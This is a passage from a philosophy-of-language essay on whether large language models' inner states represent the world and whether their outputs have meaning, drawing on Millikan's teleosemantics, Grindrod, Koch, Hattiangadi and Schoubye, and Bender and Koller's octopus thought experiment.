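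In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, turns particular inputs into outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same inner features became active for a given concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate machinery then put the answer into the right language. This makes it unlikely that those features stand for particular English words. But Anthropic had already post-trained the model, so the result cannot show that pre-training gave the features their function. It also doesn't rule out that the features represent something common to how people write in all three languages.

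### What uses the inner states?

Millikan's version of teleosemantics adds a further test by tying a representation's content to what its consumer, the system that uses it, needs in order to succeed. In an example from the essay *Teleosemantics*, monkeys respond to one alarm call by running into trees, to another by looking up and to a third by looking down, so the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake respectively.

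A language model processes text in layers, and the later layers use the activations that earlier ones compute. Training adjusts the layers to work together, so the earlier layers are a natural candidate for the producer and the later ones for the consumer. Unlike the monkeys, the later layers always respond in the same general way, by making some tokens more probable and others less.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". During pre-training, the later layers succeed if they give a high probability to the word the writer used. That word is usually "Canberra", because Canberra is the capital and the writer knew it. But if every writer had believed the capital was Sydney, predicting "Sydney" would have succeeded just as well. The later layers therefore need a fact about what the writer wrote, rather than a fact about Australia. On Millikan's account, a frog's inner state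 means food because its tongue-firing machinery needs food. The same reasoning seems to count against pre-trained models having inner states that represent the world.

The Othello case is more favourable because no writer's mistake about the board can affect the moves. Every move in the training data was legal, so the board position helps explain why a prediction succeeded. The same test also supports the distinction between human approval and running code. Later layers that have learned to please judges succeed only if the judges agree, while those that have learned to write working programs succeed only if the computer behaves as the inner states indicate.

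Many chatbots now run code, search files and act on the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the representations in such a system belong to the model, to one of its components or to the whole system. On Millikan's approach, the answer would depend on which mechanisms selection had shaped to work together. A finished model that has just been connected to a search tool has not yet been shaped by selection to work with it.

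### Whether training history should matter

Grindrod objects to the idea that post-training determines whether a model's inner states are about anything. He finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" could make that difference, since fine-tuning is not what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about anything are separate matters, because simple animals can have meaningful inner states and a system could produce impressive results without having any.

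The reply works against the objection as stated, and the premise that fine-tuning is marginal has also become less plausible. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do. Still, tuning mostly adjusts states that pre-training already created. To show that a particular state acquired a new function, one would have to show that tuning strengthened or kept it because it carried information about the world. Better answers after tuning do not show this for every state involved.

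Because their theory relies on history, Coelho Mollo and Millière also face a version of the Swampman problem. Suppose someone sets an untrained model's parameters at random, and they all happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two models would respond identically to every prompt. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained one, which they call "Swamp LLM", represents nothing, because no past selection determines which of its outputs are correct. Even brief training could start to give it the missing functions.

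In a second case, a model has only been pre-trained, but by chance its parameters match those of a model that has also been post-trained. They say that the lucky model's states have whatever content pre-training can provide, but lack the content that post-training gave to the other's. This is consistent, but it is awkward for researchers who study the insides of models. They could examine every parameter of both models and find no difference, even though the two represent different things.

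*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes to avoid this by replacing functions that come from a system's history with "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. Its parts get their functions from how they contribute to what the system is used for. So people who use a chatbot to answer factual questions give it that function, whatever its training rewarded. If an inner state helps the chatbot answer by carrying information about rashes, then the state has the function of carrying that information.

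A part can have a function even if nobody knows how it works. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted durable concrete, so according to the abstract, the minerals had the function of forming those structures. A part can also fail to perform its function, which makes misrepresentation possible. The abstract's main argument for the proposal is that researchers usually want to explain how a model performs its current tasks, which may differ from what its training rewarded.

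This fits the practice of such research well. It would also give Swamp LLM representations as soon as someone used it to answer questions, and it would reverse Butlin's verdict on GPT-3 and trivia. But it makes content depend on people's purposes. If one person uses a model to find out the truth and another uses it to imitate conspiracy theorists, the same inner state could have different functions for each. That is acceptable for explaining how a tool works for its users, but less satisfactory as an answer to Harnad's problem of how a system's states could mean something independently of the people around it.

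### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's inner states to represent the world. They argue that a text-only model can meet their two conditions through post-training. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions, but they doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching required. Linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog connects one representation with another, and the picture's own connection to dogs still needs explaining.

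Their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument about Othello. If predicting moves can select for states that track the board, then matching photographs with captions could select for states that track dogs. A dog in front of the camera normally explains both how the photograph looks and why someone captioned it "dog". CLIP might therefore have a better claim to represent dogs than a model trained only on text.

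Their argument that a body alone is not enough is more convincing. In a 2022 system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions into simple steps, and a robot carried them out. The language model received no further training based on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements could not give its inner states any functions that a model without a body would lack.

Other systems learn from physical tasks. Google DeepMind developed RT-2, a 2023 model, by taking models trained on text and images and training them further to turn camera images and a person's requests into robot movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics couple perception, action and success in training, so that at least some inner states persist because they help the robot change the world in the intended way. Millikan's test is also easier to apply here. The consumer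 is the machinery that moves the gripper, and it can pick up a cup only if there is one at the location the inner state indicates.

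## Can a model's words have meaning without a speaker's intention?

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is about pesticides, although nothing inside the photocopier represents them. The words on the page are English words, which already have meanings. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that such copies have meaning. A language model's output might likewise mean something even if nothing inside the model represents the world. But a photocopier copies sentences that somebody wrote, while a language model often produces sentences that nobody has written before, so the claim that its output has meaning needs a separate argument.

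Grindrod thinks that philosophers have mostly applied the wrong kind of theory to language models. They have mostly used theories of mental content, which explain how an inner state comes to be about something, and he accepts that pre-training alone probably does not produce such states. But whether an output is meaningful is a question about language, so he turns to theories of what makes someone's use of a word meaningful. These theories can require less of speakers, because they are using a language that other people have already made meaningful.

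### Meaning by descent

Grindrod builds his main argument on Millikan's account of words. It has four steps:

1. People keep reproducing a word partly because its stabilizing function serves both speakers and hearers.
2. A particular use of the word gets its meaning from this lineage and not from a mental state behind it. The use belongs to the lineage if the word's function helps explain why the word appeared on that occasion.
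3. Pre-training text is a record of people using words for their functions. By learning to predict where a word will occur, a model becomes sensitive to what led people to use it.
4. The word's function therefore helps explain why the model produces it, so the model's use is meaningful.

Grindrod contrasts large language models with an ant and a bigram model. The ant, an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand. The functions of those words don't help explain its path. A bigram model is a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. Grindrod groups it with the ant because its analysis is too shallow to capture why people used a word. A large language model takes account of far more of the surrounding text. He admits that a word's function explains a model's choice differently from a person's,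 and says that models use words meaningfully in a "non-human way".

He also wants his criterion to exclude a parrot trained to say a sentence, but it probably doesn't. Suppose an owner teaches a parrot to say "Good morning" because people greet each other that way. The phrase's function explains why the owner chose it, and so helps explain why the parrot says it. Similarly, a tape recorder at a station plays "Mind the gap" partly because those words warn people, which is why the operator recorded them. Even the bigram model seems to meet the criterion. It writes "York" after "New" because people have often used the two words together to refer to a city.

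Grindrod could require the function to affect how the mechanism itself selects its words. The parrot and the tape recorder would fail this requirement, though a large language model might meet it. But the recorded warning would then be meaningless too, which is hard to believe.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald suggest a better way to separate meaningful from meaningless output. They imagine a model that copies single words at random from its training text. Each copy of "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, but if the model happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance put the words together. They think that a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, can produce meaningful phrases but probably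 not longer meaningful sentences. In "Shakespeare wrote plays", for instance, only "wrote" connects the first word to the last. A large language model reliably produces sentences that people can understand because its training text consisted of such sentences, so they argue that its sentences can inherit meaning as wholes.

This fits Millikan's theory well, since grammatical forms have lineages of their own. A bigram model copies words but reproduces the pattern of a whole sentence mostly by luck. On this view the parrot's "Good morning" is a meaningful phrase, though no speaker means anything by it. Grindrod would have to accept this about the parrot, but he could keep his conclusion about language models.

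### Names and chains of communication

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Some people deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information. Others only draw on it, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Evans called the first group producers and the second consumers, though Millikan uses these terms differently. Grindrod argues that language models are only consumers. They use names but depend on people to maintain the link between a name and its bearer. This dependence is a concession to the critics, but it doesn't make the output meaningless. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, but Grindrod drops that condition.

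Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), starts instead from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Koch imagines Martha, who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. If she then asks who Obama is, she is asking about Obama, even though all she has heard about him is false. A chain of speakers connects her use of the name to him. Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. Someone who gives the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark because they like it does not meet this condition.

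Koch assumes that language models have no intentions. He argues that their design takes the place of intentions, because training makes them apply words "in just the same way" as in the texts they learned from.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Samuel Wheeler objects that training uses those texts only as data about which words follow which, not as statements about people. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference that Kant meant something by his sentences. The comparison is not very convincing. Unlike counting, training produces a system that writes "Kant" in new sentences, and it does so because earlier writers used that name for Kant. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence on a philosophical question.

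In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green objects to the phrase "in just the same way". Someone who wrote that a beach ball was red may have been looking at it, and other writers were apologizing or giving warnings. A text-only model cannot see the ball, and it may be unable to apologize. Green is right about this, but Koch needs only the weaker claim that names in a model's output still refer to their bearers.

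Green's own argument avoids the issue. Someone can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means that the dog barks. Green holds that as long as the speaker is sensitive to the sentence's grammar, the words keep their usual meaning, and the speaker can say something true without knowing what it is. He thinks language models clearly meet this standard. He also accuses Bender and colleagues of wrongly inferring that a text has no meaning because there is no communicative intent behind it. A speaker can fail to mean anything by words that are themselves meaningful.

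### Meaning by design

Wheeler agrees that chatbots' sentences can be true or false, but he explains this by what their designers wanted. His thermostat has no intentions, but when it displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", it displays a truth because its makers designed it to do so. He says designers likewise built ChatGPT to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions, and he calls this its proper function, using Millikan's term. The training text still matters for Wheeler, who holds that the output of a Swamp LLM would contain no truths.

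Descent and design give different results for a base model, which developers have pre-trained but not tuned for truth. Suppose such a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". On Grindrod's account, the resulting sentence is false because its words and grammar have their usual histories. Wheeler does not discuss base models, but his account seems to give no reason to call the sentence false. The model's purpose is to continue text, and "Sydney" may be a good continuation of a confused writer's text. Wheeler could reply that developers build base models as a step towards truthful chatbots. A sentence's meaning would then depend on the developers' plans for later products.

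Lederman and Mahowald raise a similar problem for any appeal to creators' intentions. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second produced meaningful text. The difficulty is greater for a model built to spread disinformation, because its purpose is to produce falsehoods, but its sentences can be false only if they mean something.

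Explaining meaning by design has an advantage over explaining it by inheritance from earlier uses when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person under a new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy, helped oversee the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from earlier uses, because nobody had used the name for him before.

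Millikan's theory can allow for new signs, because a new bee dance gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. To explain "Marion Starlight" the same way, we would have to show that the model has a suitable function of its own. Post-training might give it one, but it is less clear that pre-training does.

The two accounts are compatible. A sentence's descent can explain what would make it true, and the designers' purpose can explain why a chatbot fails at its job when it writes a false sentence. A base model could then write false sentences without failing at anything.

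### Which "bank"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that neither descent nor design is enough, because only intentions can settle which of several meanings an expression has. Suppose a woman texts a friend, "I'm at the bank." English has one word "bank" for a financial institution and another for the side of a river. It seems natural to say that she has used whichever one she had in mind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this with an example about the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that. But most people would judge her statement false. Her intention seems to have fixed the meaning of "bat" even though the context suggested the sports equipment.

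They then extend the argument to all words. A string of letters has no meaning in itself and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They argue that only the speaker's intentions and beliefs about what words mean can connect a particular use of the string to one set of conventions. These need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal led her to say "bat". According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), this line of thought can even lead to the claim that, without the right intentions, we could not say which words a speaker had produced, if any.

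According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a language model has no such intentions or beliefs. It is trained only on which tokens follow which, and the same kind of network can process amino acids as easily as English. The model also gives an ambiguous word the same numerical code whichever meaning is relevant. They conclude that its output has only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

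The point about numerical codes is true only of the first step in processing. Grindrod explains that a model then adjusts each word's vector according to the words around it, so it processes "bank" differently in "Ana deposited her salary at the bank" and "Ana fished from the bank".

Millikan's theory also suggests a way to tell, without appealing to an intention, which word a model has used, though none of these writers proposes it. The model would probably still have written the sentence about Ana's salary if developers had removed every text about riverbanks from its training data, but probably not if they had removed every text about financial banks. Past uses of the financial word therefore explain this output, so the output belongs to that word's lineage.

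This test won't always give an answer. If a model opens a story with "Ana waited by the bank", the word for a riverside and the word for a financial institution may both have contributed. Green accepts that there is sometimes no fact of the matter. His example is "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A mention of the four causes would show that it refers to the philosopher, but some texts contain no such clue.

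Grindrod mentions another proposal, from the philosopher Eliot Michaelson, that later events can help determine what a word refers to. If Ana's story continues "She dipped her feet in the water", the bank was a riverbank all along. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same opening might lead to a river in one run and a cashier in another. The opening would then mean something different in each run, and its meaning would remain unsettled if the story stopped there. That may be acceptable in fiction, but it is less satisfactory for an instruction that someone has to follow at once.

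Unresolved cases like these show that some outputs have no definite meaning, but not that all outputs lack one. Sita's case doesn't show this either. A speaker's intention can override the context, but context may still settle the meaning when there is no intention. Words like "that" are a bigger problem for Grindrod. He concedes that theories which explain such words without intentions often rely on gestures or on what people can see around them, and a text-only model has little or no access to either.

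Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a further argument against Lederman and Mahowald that also threatens Grindrod's view. They imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* would produce the same outputs, so they conclude that models respond to patterns that accompany meaning and not to meaning itself. But a photocopier would also produce the same page if the words on it had meant something else, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful.

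The critics can answer that a photocopier preserves a text that somebody intended, whereas a model produces new texts. The disagreement is then about whether a new sentence can get its meaning from the histories of its words and grammar alone. Millikan's theory gives some reason to think it can, because a sentence's truth condition depends on rules already established for its words and grammar.

### The octopus's messages

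Applying these accounts to Bender and Koller's octopus, O, takes some inference. Suppose O, pretending to be B, telegraphs A, "Bears cannot climb trees." O learned these words from A and B, who learned them from other English speakers, and he uses them according to the patterns in A and B's messages. On the account based on descent, "bears" therefore refers to bears and the sentence is false, even though O has never seen a bear and has no belief about whether bears can climb.

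O is lonely and wants A to keep writing, so in Millikan's terms O's purpose gives the message the further function of getting another reply. The message can do this whether or not bears climb trees. The sentence has a truth condition because of its history, but O's reason for sending it has nothing to do with its truth.

Suppose that B had built a machine to give A reliable advice, and that it learned from the same messages as O and sent the same sentence. Grindrod's account treats O's message and the machine's alike, as false. Wheeler's account yields a clear result only for the machine's message, which is false because B designed the machine to produce truths. Nobody designed O to do that, and O himself wants company.

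Bender would presumably say that neither O nor the machine means anything by the sentence, though she could allow that it has a conventional meaning in English. She might judge the machine's message differently if B remained accountable for the advice, given the test that Bender and colleagues proposed in 2021.

If A climbs a tree and the bear follows her, Grindrod can say she believed a false message. On Bender's view, A read a message into O's signals herself and was misled by it.
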